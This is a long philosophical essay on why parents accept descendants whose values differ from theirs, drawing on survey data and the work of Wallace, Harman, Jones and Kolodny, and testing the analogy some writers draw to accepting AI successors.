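# Why people accept descendants whose values differ from their own

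## What it means to accept descendants with different values

Accepting one's descendants means being glad, or at least not sorry on balance, that they exist. A descendant is someone who comes after a person or group by birth, adoption or upbringing. In every generation, parents and grandparents see younger people take up values they do not share. They argue and sometimes grieve over it, but few wish their children had never been born. Why people accept descendants with whom they deeply disagree is a question for ethics and the study of families. It has recently become a practical question too, because some writers on artificial intelligence argue that AI systems are related to humanity roughly as children are to their parents.

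In one family, for example, the grandparents, Teresa and Frank, are Catholics who go to Mass every day and regard faith as the most important thing they had to pass on. Their daughter Joan stopped believing at twenty-two. She thinks a good life consists of useful work, independence and decency to other people, and she brought up her son Peter without a religion. Peter, now thirty, is a Buddhist. He can't believe in his grandparents' God, and he thinks his mother's career is repetitive work that gets her nowhere. The three generations disagree about what life is for. Teresa and Frank pray for both Joan and Peter, and they would be horrified by the suggestion that it would have been better if neither had been born.

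Joan's case is not unusual. Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* that 35% of American adults have moved away from their childhood religion, most of them by the age of thirty. Peter's path is rarer, since 3% of adults grew up without a religion and now have one. Among parents whose children are all grown up, 64% say the children share their religion. These figures leave out a lot of milder disagreement, because a Methodist who becomes a Baptist does not count as having switched.

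Regret is much less common than disagreement. *How many parents regret having children* (Piotrowski, 2021) reviews two national surveys. In the American one, 7% of parents over 45 answered "0" when asked how many children they would have if they could start again. In the German one, 8% of parents fully agreed that they would choose not to have children, and another 11% rather agreed. Those German parents tended to think that parenthood had held back their own development and demanded too much sacrifice, and regret was more frequent in poorer households. Disagreement with their children over values is not among these reasons, but this is weak evidence that it plays no part. Piotrowski's own first survey, of Polish parents, covered their health, their money and their own childhoods, and their children were six and a half years old on average, probably too young to have left the Church.

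### Four attitudes

Teresa has several attitudes to Joan. She accepts Joan, in that she is glad Joan exists. She does not endorse Joan's values, because endorsing them would mean judging them right or good, and she thinks her daughter is mistaken about the most important question there is. She is close to Joan, in that they talk most days and enjoy it. She is also content to leave the house and the family graves in Joan's hands, and eventually to leave the world to Joan and everyone else's children.

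Any of these can be missing while the others remain. A father who has not spoken to his son for ten years may still recoil from the thought of his son never having existed. A couple can be fond of their daughter and think her values sound, yet not trust her with the farm. Family sociologists already distinguish some of these. Intergenerational Solidarity Theory, the framework used in *Intergenerational cohesion, cultural continuity, and ageing in the United Arab Emirates*, treats emotional closeness, contact, practical support and agreement in values as related but distinct dimensions of family ties. Later versions added conflict. *Digital and Non-Digital Solidarity between Older Parents and Their Middle-Aged Children* explains that conflict and affection are not opposites and can occur together in the same relationship.

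Arguments about AI mostly concern the willingness to hand over control. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Barnett writes that he would be happy to give AI systems some control of the future even if their values differed from his. He compares this to giving some control to human children who do not share his exact values. But a parent can accept a child without being willing to hand over control. It is also hard to tell how willing past generations were, because they had so little choice. People hand over the world because they age and die. They do so gradually, to many heirs who disagree among themselves, and they might not have chosen this arrangement even though they put up with it.

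### The inference to AI successors

An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that takes over humanity's leading role in shaping the future. Ordinary family life seems to yield an argument for being relaxed about the values of such a successor. The economist Robin Hanson is its best-known author, for instance in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Set out in steps, the argument is this:

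1. Most people accept human descendants whose values differ from their own.
2. They make no mistake in doing so.
3. AI successors would also have values that differ from those of people now alive.
4. So the difference in values is not, by itself, a reason to reject AI successors.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. If Frank rightly forgives his brother a debt of a thousand dollars, a stranger who owes Frank the same amount cannot conclude that the debt is no reason to insist on repayment. It was a reason in the brother's case too, but something else outweighed it. Similarly, Teresa may count Joan's unbelief against her but give more weight to some other fact. The argument therefore needs another premise, that whatever explains or justifies accepting human descendants (the ground of acceptance) is also present in AI successors. Without that premise, the family example shows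 only that a difference in values does not rule out acceptance when the ground is present.

A defender of the argument could answer that the difference in values never counted against Joan, so nothing had to outweigh it. This would save the fourth step, but the lack of a reason to reject someone is not a reason to be glad of them. Teresa has no objection to the values of a child in Lisbon she has never heard of, but she isn't especially glad of that child either. To justify anything like the welcome that parents give their children, the defender still has to show that the ground for it is present in the AI case.

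The word "differ" appears in both the first and third premises, but it may mean a much larger gap in one than in the other. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz retells a debate in which Katja Grace suggested that people's instrumental values change a great deal, while a core, such as valuing the experience of happiness, changes much less. She thought AI could have any values at all. Hanson, by contrast, thought the main lesson of anthropology was how much human values can vary. If Grace is right, Joan and Peter's values differ little from Teresa's compared with how much an AI successor's might, so we can infer little about AI successors from their case.

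Even a sound version of the argument would have a narrow conclusion, because an AI successor that killed the people who came before it would be objectionable for doing so, whatever it valued. One contributor to the discussion *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* makes a similar objection, that humans differ from their ancestors but don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate them.

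### Partiality and agent-relative reasons

Joan is kind and good at her job, which is a reason for anybody to be pleased that she exists. She is also Teresa's daughter, and that is a reason for Teresa which the people next door do not have. Philosophers call a reason of this second sort agent-relative: one person has it and others may lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives Thomas Nagel's test, which is whether the general form of the reason includes an essential reference to the person who has it. Suppose that someone has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Two principles could lie behind it, where *p* is any person and *A* any event:

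- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Under the first principle, the friendship is incidental. You would have equal reason to call a stranger who would enjoy the call as much, so the reason is agent-neutral. Under the second, *p* appears in both the condition and the conclusion, so different people get different aims.

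Partiality is special concern for particular people because of one's relation to them. In *The ethics of partiality*, Lange (2022) counts attitudes as well as actions as partial, so acceptance, which is an attitude, can be partial too. Lange also separates the partiality that morality permits from the partiality that it requires. For example, someone may give a small pleasure to an old friend even if a stranger would get more out of it, but would do no wrong by choosing the stranger. Someone who neglected their own child to do more good elsewhere would, on most views, wrong the child.

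Both distinctions bear on the missing premise. If Teresa's reason is agent-neutral, such as that Joan's life is happy and does others good, then an AI successor could supply the same reason if it could have a life of that kind. If her reason is that Joan is *hers*, the question becomes whether an AI system could be somebody's, or humanity's, in the relevant way, and the system's merits can't settle that. The essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's complaint about people who fear future AIs more than future humans as a charge of arbitrary in-group partiality. That charge depends on the partiality being arbitrary, and hardly anyone thinks that favouring one's own child is. Lange takes the common view to be that partiality is sometimes permitted and sometimes required. If partiality towards human descendants is only permitted, a person who would rather leave the world to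 machines does nothing wrong in preferring them. If it is required, that person would be giving away something they owe to existing children.

### Near and remote descendants

The descendants discussed so far have been near descendants, meaning people Teresa knows. Remote descendants are people she will never meet, such as Peter's great-grandchildren, so any feelings she has about them must be based on something other than knowing them.

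Teresa knows Joan's laugh, her temper and what she was like at six, so Joan's values are only one of many things Teresa knows about her. She can know a descendant in the year 2200 only by description, and most of that description may concern what people will then believe and care about. Values may therefore matter little in the acceptance of near descendants and a great deal in the acceptance of remote ones. A reader commenting on the essay *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* suggests something similar. The reader thinks people rarely give moral weight to descendants simply as descendants. They are attached to particular people they have relationships with, and more widely to humanity because of the traits that humans share. Only the wider attachment might extend to a descendant in 2200.

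An AI successor that arrived within a few decades might be as foreign to people as a remote descendant, yet live alongside them. Families have little experience of this, because large differences in values usually come with large distances in time, so people seldom have to live with descendants who are very strange to them. Human descendants could raise the same difficulty if values changed faster. *AI fear is mostly fear of future* points out that with fast enough cultural change, even human descendants with very different values could overlap with the generation that finds them strange, and be more powerful than it.

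### Three hypotheses about the role of values

How much values affect people's acceptance of their descendants is partly an empirical question. Three possible answers should be distinguished because they lead to different predictions and would have different implications for AI successors.

| Hypothesis | Small differences | Very large differences | What follows for AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|
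| Values never mattered | No loss of acceptance | No loss, even if the descendant is cruel | Their values settle nothing, and other grounds decide |
| Values matter only below a floor | No loss | Acceptance ends once the descendant falls below the floor | The question is whether they would stay above it |
| Acceptance falls steadily as values diverge | Some loss | Heavy loss, with no sharp break | The question is how far they would diverge, and whether another ground makes up for it |

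What parents hope their children will value doesn't show what they would require in order to accept them. According to the Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children*, 35% of American parents with children under 18 thought it extremely or very important that their children grow up to share their religious views, and 16% said so of their political views. Aaron Earls, summarising Pew's findings, gives 94% for being honest and ethical and 81% for helping others in need. Parents therefore seem to care more about decency than about shared religion or politics, which could suggest that acceptance has a floor of basic decency. But a mother may want honesty in her son more than anything and still be glad of him when he turns out to be a liar. If there is a floor, families may also put it at different heights, since the share who thought passing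 on their religious views was this important ranged from 70% among White evangelical parents to 8% among parents with no religion.

The best evidence for a steady decline concerns closeness. Ogle, Suitor and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Religious Value Similarity and Mother-Adult Child Relations*, studied two generations of adult children in 147 families. In both generations, how much children felt they shared their mother's religious values was associated with how close and how tense the relationship was. The association was stronger for the 59-year-olds with mothers of 88 than for the 29-year-olds with mothers of 59. He, Suitor and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Religious Value Similarity Shape Mother-Adult Child Relations Over Time*, used the same long-running research project to compare 291 adult children's answers from 2008–2011 and 2020–2021. Those who saw more similarity were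 closer to their mothers both times. Similarity was also associated with less tension in the later round, but only for daughters.

These results fit a gradual decline in closeness as values diverge, but closeness can fall a long way before a parent wishes a child had not been born. Both analyses also rely on the child's impression of similarity, and a daughter who gets on with her mother may assume for that reason that they agree.

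The hypothesis that values never mattered is the hardest to test in ordinary families, because their differences are too small to threaten it. A strong test would need an extreme case, such as Joan becoming a torturer, and the hypothesis would survive only if Teresa were still glad of her. Each of the three hypotheses could also be true of a different part of acceptance. Closeness might decline steadily with disagreement, trust might require the child's values to meet some minimum standard, and gladness that the child exists might not depend on values at all. In that case, a parent's unconditional acceptance of a child would not be evidence about whether that child, or anything else, should be given control of the future.

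A caution for all three is that values do not necessarily grow further apart with each generation. Peter keeps fasts, sits in silence for an hour each morning and believes that worldly success is not enough. On some days his grandmother finds him easier to understand than she finds Joan.

### Cases that separate the grounds

Teresa has many possible grounds for accepting Joan. She gave birth to Joan, brought her up, grew attached to her, and taught her a language and many habits. They also both have human bodies and share most of a moral outlook. As long as all of these grounds are present, nobody can tell which of them explain Teresa's acceptance. Cases in which one ground is present and another is absent can help separate them. Adoptive parents bring up a child without a genetic tie, while a child who grew up with another family and turns up at forty has the genetic tie without the upbringing.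 A convert to a distant religion may keep the family's affection but lose much of its culture. Where no real family provides the needed case, we may be able to imagine a change to Teresa's, though people's reactions to invented cases are a less reliable guide than how they treat their own children.

This method has two difficulties. First, real cases rarely differ in only one respect. Adoptive parents, for example, have usually gone to great trouble to have a child, so their acceptance may reflect their commitment as much as the unimportance of genes. Second, acceptance may have more than one sufficient ground. If Teresa would accept an adopted Joan because she had raised her, and a long-lost Joan because she had borne her, then removing either ground alone would not end her acceptance, and each would wrongly seem irrelevant. An AI successor might lack several of these grounds at once, so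 the most relevant family cases are those in which several are missing together, but acceptance is also least certain in those cases.

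## Attachment after the fact: why parents are glad of the children they have

Teresa may have wanted a child for years before Joan was born, but she could not yet have wanted or loved Joan in particular. Once she loved Joan, she could hardly wish that Joan had never been born. She had loved her for twenty-two years by the time Joan lost her faith. If acceptance rests on attachment, that would explain why a disagreement that came so late did little to weaken it.

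Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of gladness through a harder case, invented by Derek Parfit, in which a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. She is too young to look after a child well, and having one now means she will miss much of her education. Years later she loves her daughter and can't bring herself to wish that she had waited. Most people who write about the case accept both that the decision was bad and that the mother can't regret it. The difficulty is explaining how both can be true.

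### Regret and affirmation

R. Jay Wallace gave this case a central place in his book *The View from Here* (2013). In *Replies*, he restates the argument for three critics, beginning with what it is to value someone. Valuing a person partly means being disposed to feel anxious when they are in danger, satisfied when they do well, and sad when they come to harm. Regret is another of these feelings, and it concerns past harm. Someone who never felt regret over what had happened to a friend would not really care about the friend, even though regret may seem pointless because nobody can change the past.

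Regret in this weak sense is compatible with almost anything. The young mother can be sorry about the schooling she missed and her daughter's hard start. Wallace denies only that she can have all-in regret, which Karen Jones explains in *Regret and Affirmation* as a settled feeling of pain or sorrow combined with a preference, on balance, that things had gone otherwise. The preference is something like an intention. Someone who intends to go running at five if the weather is fine has settled what to do in that event, and someone with all-in regret has settled what she would do if, impossibly, she could go back. To affirm something is to judge it valuable in some respect and to prefer, on balance, that it not have been otherwise. Affirmation often comes with joy but does not require it. Since the two preferences contradict each other, nobody who is thinking clearly can have both about the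 same thing.

Wallace's most contested claim is that affirmation spreads backwards. For the young mother, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. She loves her daughter, so she affirms her daughter's existence.
2. If she had not conceived at fourteen, her daughter would never have existed.
3. Anyone who affirms something, and knows that something else was necessary for it, must affirm that as well in order to be consistent.
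4. So she must affirm her decision to conceive at fourteen, and she can't have all-in regret about it.

The second step relies on what Wallace calls the realism condition, which requires the mother to consider only what was likely to have happened if she had waited. Wallace agrees that she can coherently wish that a doctor had frozen the embryo that became her daughter and implanted it ten years later. But no doctor was going to do that, so if she had decided against conceiving at fourteen, her daughter would not have existed. The third step applies a principle about intention. If I know that only the night train will get me to Rome by tomorrow, I don't really intend to be there tomorrow unless I also intend to take that train.

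People can be glad about something in the past without being glad about the circumstances that made it good. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, gives the example of someone who is glad to have taken an umbrella to work, given that it rained, but need not be glad that it rained. Wallace calls this attitude conditional affirmation and thinks love for a person typically brings unconditional affirmation.

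None of this makes the girl's decision any better. Thomas Nagel's review of *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books illustrates the point with a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport. You miss your flight, and the plane crashes with no survivors. You can't regret that your friend broke the promise, but they still should have kept it.

Teresa's position is easier than the young mother's. Joan would have existed even if she had kept her faith, so Teresa can affirm Joan and still have all-in regret about the loss of faith, just as someone can be glad they went boating and wish the weather had been better. She can be glad of Joan without softening her view of Joan's values.

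### The non-identity problem

Suppose a girl has a daughter. If she had waited until she was twenty-five, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, so it is surprisingly hard to say whom she harmed by not waiting. Harman (2009) points out in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that waiting would not have been better for the daughter, who would not have existed, even though people are inclined to tell the girl that she should have waited for her child's sake. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A choice seems wrong partly because it gives a child a poor start in life, yet that child has a life worth living and could not have had a better start.

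The problem matters here because it affects regret. If the mother had taken the better course and waited, she would have had a different child, rather than the same daughter with a calmer home and an older parent, and her own life would have been more or less another woman's.

A small change in timing is enough to change who is born, so the same is true of many ordinary decisions, not just reckless ones. Suppose that Teresa and Frank moved from a village to a city two years before Joan was born, and that Teresa believes a child brought up in the village would have kept the faith. If they had stayed, they would almost certainly have conceived on a different day, and a different child would have grown up there, perhaps a devout one. If Wallace is right, Teresa can't have all-in regret about the move, because that would mean preferring that child to Joan. If they had moved when Joan was ten,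 Teresa could have all-in regret about it, because Joan would have existed either way.

Many of the events that make generations differ in their values also affect who meets whom and when they have children. In *La Révolution est un bloc?*, James Lenman makes this point about the two world wars, which uprooted enormous numbers of people at the age when they marry and start families. He says it would be better if the wars had never happened, but that it is perhaps difficult to seriously wish for that. Ancestors who would have preferred more like-minded descendants could often have had them only in place of the ones they came to love.

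### Whether love has to approve of the past

Wallace argues that if affirming a person means affirming whatever was necessary for that person to exist, it is arbitrary to stop at the decision to conceive. Most people have ancestors who met because of some war, famine or conquest. Jones works out that to affirm the people she loves, she would have to affirm the Great Irish Potato Famine, among other things. Wallace accepts that our attachments commit us to affirming events that nobody could consider worth affirming, and he calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

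Jones thinks the mistake comes earlier, and she first objects to how people reach an all-in verdict about the past. Loving someone gives me reasons that ought to count in the verdict, but it does not follow that they are the only ones. A million deaths also count, for everybody. I might weigh the two kinds of reason together, or I might see that they conflict and decline to give an all-in verdict.

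Her second complaint is about love itself. Loving you gives me reason to take joy in your existence, and if I took none, you could fairly doubt that I loved you. But you would have no reason to doubt it if I judged the history that led to you impartially and found it appalling. Jones argues that my attachment has to shape how I see you, but that this is no reason to let it shape how I see the famine.

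Wallace replies that Jones is describing appreciation, which is less than attachment. A visitor can delight in Venice and remain deeply ambivalent about how the Venetians got their money. But loving a person means being invested in them, and Wallace asks whether anyone would want a parent who was ambivalent, or even sorry, about having brought them into the world. This objection has some force when the history in question is a parent's own decision, since a daughter might well be hurt to learn that her mother would, on balance, rather have waited. It has much less force when the history is a famine, since hardly any daughter would be hurt to learn that her mother condemned the famine without reservation. Wallace also concedes that he has no argument that purely conditional affirmation is incoherent. He finds it humanly unrealistic, a claim that parents' own reports can test.

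The two agree that love makes a person glad the loved one exists, whatever the merits of the choices that led there, and this point matters most for the acceptance of descendants. They disagree about whether the person must also be glad of those choices. If Jones is right, someone can accept a descendant wholeheartedly and still say, without qualification, that the descendant should never have been made.

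### "I'll be glad I did it"

People also use the gladness they expect to feel as a guide to what they should do. Harman gives the example of deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She concludes that she should work on the paper because, if she does, she will be glad tomorrow that she did. The fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should conceive now because, if she does, she will be glad she did. Harman asks why this reasoning looks terrible when her own looks excellent.

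Her other main example is a deaf baby whose parents could choose a cochlear implant, a surgically implanted device that would let him understand speech. They have deaf friends whose deafness has greatly shaped their interests, friendships and characters. These friends don't wish that a doctor had cured them in infancy, and neither do their parents, who love them as they are. The baby's parents foresee that they will feel the same about their son if he stays deaf, and conclude that they should not choose the implant.

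Harman argues that it is entirely reasonable for the young mother to prefer, later on, that her daughter exist, because this is a preference about someone she loves. Love does not cloud her judgment, since she can hold this preference while admitting that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and that she would have loved the other child just as much. The mistake must therefore lie in using the later preference to justify the earlier decision.

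She identifies a principle that would justify that step and calls it Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have some reasonable preference in the future, and expects to be no worse informed and no worse a judge of value then than she is today, she should have that preference already. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about belief. If I know that tomorrow, with evidence at least as good as today's, I will reasonably think that a bridge is unsafe, I should think so now. The principle about belief is plausible because beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days.

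Preferences have no fixed target of this kind, because which ones are reasonable depends partly on whom a person loves, and that changes. At fourteen, the girl has no daughter to love and plenty of reasons to wait. By twenty-four she loves the daughter she had, which makes it reasonable for her to prefer that she conceived when she did. Her later self is neither misinformed nor confused, yet at fourteen she has good reason not to share that preference, so Reflection for Desires is false.

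The same reasoning supports the opposite choice. Suppose the girl waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She will love him and be glad she did not conceive at fourteen, because then Tommy would not exist. She will be glad of whichever choice she makes, so the reasoning implies that she both should and should not conceive at fourteen, which is a contradiction.

A girl of fourteen can see that she would do much better to wait before having a child, so Harman also denies that both options are fine just because she would be glad of either. Comparing how glad each choice would make her doesn't help, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence, and the comparison would favour having the child almost every time. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children and whose family would be considerably worse off with a fifth. If Mary has the child, she will find it unbearable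 to think of that child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased to have been sensible.

In the cinema case, Harman should work on her paper because it matters more than the film, and she will be glad tomorrow for the same reason. Her expected gladness is therefore a sign of a reason she already has. Expected gladness is not such a sign when it would come from love for someone the choice brings into existence, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

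In the deafness case, unlike the young mother's, the child already exists and will be the same individual whatever the parents choose, so they can't appeal to the non-identity problem. Harman believes that a hearing life would be better for him, but she doesn't need this to reject the inference. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Impossibility of Regret*, thinks the right choice is much less clear in such a case than in the young mother's. But how the parents will feel in twenty years does not settle which choice is right.

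Raising a child to have certain values is more like the deafness case than the young mother's, because it also concerns what an existing child will become. Joan's independence and plain speaking may owe a lot to her break with the Church. Teresa might hesitate to wish the break away if Joan would have been almost unrecognisable without it. Or she might wish it away without hesitation, since, as Harman says, one can love a child and still wish she were more sensitive to other people's feelings. Either way, parents' contentment with how their children turned out is poor evidence that it didn't matter beforehand what values the children would have, because the parents would probably have been about as content if their children had turned out differently.

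### Parents who regret having children

If attachment reliably follows birth and rules out all-in regret, few parents should say that they would rather not have had children. How few depends considerably on who asks and how. Piotrowski asked two national samples of Polish parents whether they would become parents if they could go back in time and decide again, allowing only a yes or no. IPOL (2026), a research group at the University of Iowa, recovered data from a lost 1981 Iowa poll and put the same question to a national sample 45 years later. YouGov's *The expense of having children is the most common main reason* reports how much regret British parents have.

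| Survey | Parents asked | What they had to say | Share expressing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piotrowski, first survey | 1,175 in Poland, aged 18–40 | Whether they would become parents again | 13.6% would choose a life without children |
| Piotrowski, second survey | 1,280 in Poland, aged 18–30 | The same | 10.7% |
| IPOL, 1981 poll | About 800 in Iowa | Whether they would have more, the same number, fewer or no children | 2.2% would have none |
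| IPOL, 2026 poll | About 645 across the United States | The same | 6.0% would have none |
| YouGov | Parents and guardians in Britain | How much regret they have | 3% have at least a moderate amount, and 91% none at all |

The two IPOL polls cover different populations, so they are weak evidence that regret has tripled. *Regretting mother- and fatherhood in Switzerland* (Fritsch and Gilgen, 2026) reviews earlier studies in Spain, Poland and Germany, which found that between 5% and 20% of parents regretted having children. The top of that range depends on a broad definition of regret. *Regrets?* (Shtrauchler, 2016) reports that 19% of German mothers and 20% of German fathers would prefer a life without children, but these figures appear to include parents who only somewhat agreed.

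Some parents may also hide their regret. To get around this, Fritsch and Gilgen asked 3,384 Swiss women and men a sensitive question paired with a harmless one. Participants reported only whether their two answers matched, so nobody could work out what any individual thought. Mothers and fathers regretted parenthood equally often, though for different reasons.

Researchers have linked regret to the burdens of parenthood and the circumstances in which people become parents. In Piotrowski's first survey, 27.3% of single parents regretted having children, against 9.8% of married ones, as did 21.4% of parents in serious financial difficulty, against 13.7% of those with no money problems. In the second survey, 15.7% of parents whose child had a chronic illness or disability expressed regret, against 9.8% of other parents. Regretful parents were much more burnt out and identified less with being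 a parent. Piotrowski suggests that Poland's strict abortion law may have left some people with children they had not wanted. For *'It wasn't what I was suited for'*, Bodin (2023) interviewed six Swedish mothers who had never longed for children and had them partly because of other people's wishes and a general belief that all women want them.

Disagreement over values is again missing from the list, but the children in Piotrowski's surveys were too young to test this well. Older parents are more informative because their children have had time to turn out differently from what their parents hoped. In IPOL's 2026 poll, parents over 65 were more likely than younger ones to say they would have the same number of children again. This is weak evidence against the idea that parents come to regret their children as the children's values diverge from theirs, because a national sample of this size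 contains few parents over 65 and they differ from younger parents in many other ways.

Some parents love their children but regret becoming parents, which presents a problem for Wallace. The sociologist Orna Donath interviewed twenty-three such women, and Heffernan and Stone (2021) recount in *#regrettingmotherhood in Germany* that her study set off a fierce public argument there. According to First Things' *Love, and Be Silent*, she chose Israeli women who said they would not become mothers if they could go back knowing what they knew now, and who thought that motherhood had no advantages or that its disadvantages outweighed them. In The Forward's interview *What Happens When an Israeli Woman Admits to Regretting Motherhood*, Donath complains that people leave no room for regretting motherhood while loving one's children.

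A defender of Wallace could say that these women regret being mothers, and might be delighted for their children to exist if someone else had mothered them. Like the young mother's wish for a frozen embryo, this regret is consistent with affirming the child. But Donath asked what they would do if they could go back, and realistically, if they hadn't become mothers, their children wouldn't exist. If the women understood this and meant their answer, they love people whose existence they would, on balance, have prevented. Jones's view can account for such women, but Wallace's can't unless he doubts that they love their children or that they were thinking clearly. Attachment seems to make all-in regret unusual and difficult, but not impossible.

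### Gladness about AI systems

An AI system could meet this ground more easily than most other grounds for acceptance. People would only have to become attached to it, and it would not need to share their genes, culture or values. Wallace allows that people can be attached to projects as well as to other people. An engineer who has spent ten years building a system might be unable to wish that she had spent them differently, and someone who has talked to it every evening might feel the same. If they would both be sorry if it had never existed, they accept it in much the way Teresa accepts Joan.

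Their gladness would not be evidence that building the system was right. The engineer would probably have grown just as fond of a system with quite different values, in the same way that the girl would have grown to love Tommy. Like the fourteen-year-old, anyone deciding today whether to build an AI successor can predict the attachment but doesn't yet have it. They have to decide on other grounds, such as what the system would do and what would happen to people now alive. If Jones is right, people could become attached to the system and still condemn the decision to build it.

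An AI system might also be glad of its own values, if it could be glad of anything. Joe Carlsmith responds in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* to Hanson's point that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not make them more Greek. He remarks that basically everyone created with certain values is glad that the process did not produce agents with different values instead. His example is a future that people have mistakenly filled with beings who want as much suffering as possible. Those beings would be glad that nobody had interfered with their values, since interference would have meant less suffering, but their gladness is not evidence about whether people should have interfered.

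The fact that successors would be pleased with their own values doesn't help anyone choose which values to give them, because creatures with kinder values would be equally pleased with theirs. A defender of such successors might argue that satisfied desires are good in themselves, but if so, that is at most a reason to make some satisfied creatures rather than none.

What people say about AI systems they already use can still be useful evidence. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) discusses a woman who is deciding whether to have children and asks parents how having them has affected their lives. Harman advises probing the parents' reasons for saying that life is better with children. Their answers provide some useful evidence if they have thought about what they gained and lost and what the alternative would have been like, but none if their only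 reason is that their particular child would not otherwise exist. Similarly, if a man is glad of an AI system because it caught an error in his prescription, others can consider that benefit when deciding whether to build more. If he is glad of it only because he would miss it, they learn only that he is attached to it.

Attachment gives people little reason to be glad of remote descendants, human or artificial. Teresa can predict that people alive in 2200 will love these descendants, but by Harman's argument her prediction does not give her the same reason to be glad of them now.

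## Parental love and the reasons it gives

Attachment explains why Teresa can't wish Joan away. But people also grow attached to bad husbands and to jobs that make them ill, and their friends are sometimes right to tell them to leave. Most people think, though, that Teresa is right to love her daughter whatever Joan comes to value, which suggests that she has a good reason beyond attachment. If so, that reason might also apply to descendants nobody has had the chance to grow attached to.

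Philosophers usually treat this as part of the wider question of what justifies partiality. Most of their examples are about whom to help, but partiality also covers attitudes. A reason to take special joy in Joan's life is close to a reason to be glad of it.

### Projects, relationships and individuals

The philosopher Simon Keller uses an example to separate the three main accounts of what justifies partiality. As Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* retells it, two houses are on fire, with two strangers in one and your parents in the other, and you have time to save only one pair. If projects justify partiality, you would explain saving your parents by saying, "They are *my* parents." If relationships justify it, you would say, "They are my *parents*." If the individuals themselves justify it, you would say, "They are Mike and Jean."

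The account based on projects goes back to Bernard Williams, who thought that some of a person's projects help to make them who they are and give their life meaning. Bringing up Joan was a project of this kind for Teresa. Whether it failed when Joan stopped believing depends on how Teresa would describe it. If she set out to raise a Catholic, it failed and her reason for partiality ended with it, but it succeeded if her aim was to raise an honest woman who could look after herself. Many parents would find it hard to say which they were doing, yet on this account their reason for partiality depends on the answer.

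The account also has trouble explaining duties. Lange points out that someone who gives up playing the drums does nothing wrong, whereas a mother who gave up on her fifteen-year-old daughter would wrong her. Defenders reply that a shared project can create duties between two people, but some duties seem to outlast any project. In *Parental Partiality and Future Children*, Douglas describes a parent who has no plans involving an estranged child and can no longer have a loving relationship with them. If that child fell into desperate need, the parent would surely still have a special reason to help.

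If Teresa's reason for loving Joan is their relationship, Joan's unbelief matters much less. Joan is her daughter and they share a long past, and neither fact changed when Joan stopped going to Mass. The usual objection to this view is that when Teresa lies awake worrying, she is thinking about Joan and hardly at all about their relationship. Defenders answer that valuing a relationship can consist largely of caring about the other person.

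Keller prefers the account based on individuals. He thinks that Teresa's reason comes from Joan's own worth, and that their relationship merely lets that worth count for Teresa in a way it doesn't for the neighbours. Whether a change in Joan's values matters depends on what her worth consists in. If it is the worth that any person has, losing her faith doesn't affect it, but if it lies in her being this particular stubborn, funny, devout girl, some of it may have gone. Critics also object that the account was supposed to show why Teresa may put Joan before strangers who also have claims on Teresa, but seems to imply that the strangers have no such claims.

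### Shared history

Niko Kolodny, who has developed the relationship account in detail, asks why family and friendship give people special reasons when having the same blood type does not. His main answer, as Nina Brewer-Davis sets it out in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, is that family and friends have a history of dealings with each other. He compares two travellers. One gets help from many people along the road, while the other gets all the same help from a single companion. The first owes thanks to each helper and can move on once he has repaid them. The second has an open-ended reason to care about his companion.

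Kolodny calls the link between single encounters and a long history "resonance". The right response to the history resembles the right responses to the encounters that make it up, but is more than the sum of those responses. Gratitude is the right response to one kindness, while twenty years of kindness from the same person makes something more like loyalty appropriate. On this view, Teresa's reason to love Joan is their shared history of fevers, birthdays and arguments, and Joan can't undo that history by changing her mind about God.

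Brewer-Davis thinks Kolodny leaves out the most important part. Kolodny doesn't explain why single encounters matter, and many seem not to. Two people may become friends over coffee every week without any one meeting making a difference. He also doesn't explain why a hundred encounters with one person should count for more than one encounter with each of a hundred people.

Brewer-Davis's own explanation is that people who spend time together shape each other's beliefs, desires and values, which are much of what makes them who they are. So each has a reason to acknowledge the other's part in shaping them, and some responsibility for how the other has turned out. One person's influence over many years also has a coherence that scattered influences lack. She compares the first to a story by a single author, and the second to a story that people write by passing round a sheet of paper and adding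 a sentence each.

This addition works well for families whose members disagree. She notes that people rarely adopt each other's ideas whole, and that exposure to one idea often leads to a different one. Joan's respect for useful work may have grown out of her mother's warnings about idleness. Teresa could have shaped Joan deeply without making her a copy of herself, so their disagreement doesn't show that their tie is weak.

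But people also shape each other by cruelty, so mutual shaping is not always a reason for gladness. Brewer-Davis is inclined to say that an abusive relationship creates special reasons too, though they may be reasons to be angry or to stay away. If she is right, the fact that Teresa and Joan shaped each other shows only that Joan should matter to Teresa in some special way. To show that Teresa should be glad of Joan, we would have to add that most of their history was loving. The account also has difficulty explaining Teresa's love for Joan within an hour of her birth, when they had almost no history. Brewer-Davis accepts that mutual influence can't explain why a parent should start a relationship with a newborn.

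### Whether love finds value or creates it

In *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt (2000) treats parents' love for very young children as the purest example of love. He says he loved his own children before he knew much about their characters or merits, so he can't have loved them for their merits. He defines love as a concern for someone's good that is disinterested, fixed on that particular person, and outside the lover's control. Someone who wants to help the poor can help any poor person, but a father would not accept an equally deserving girl in exchange for his daughter. Frankfurt concludes that children become valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and do not earn that love by being valuable.

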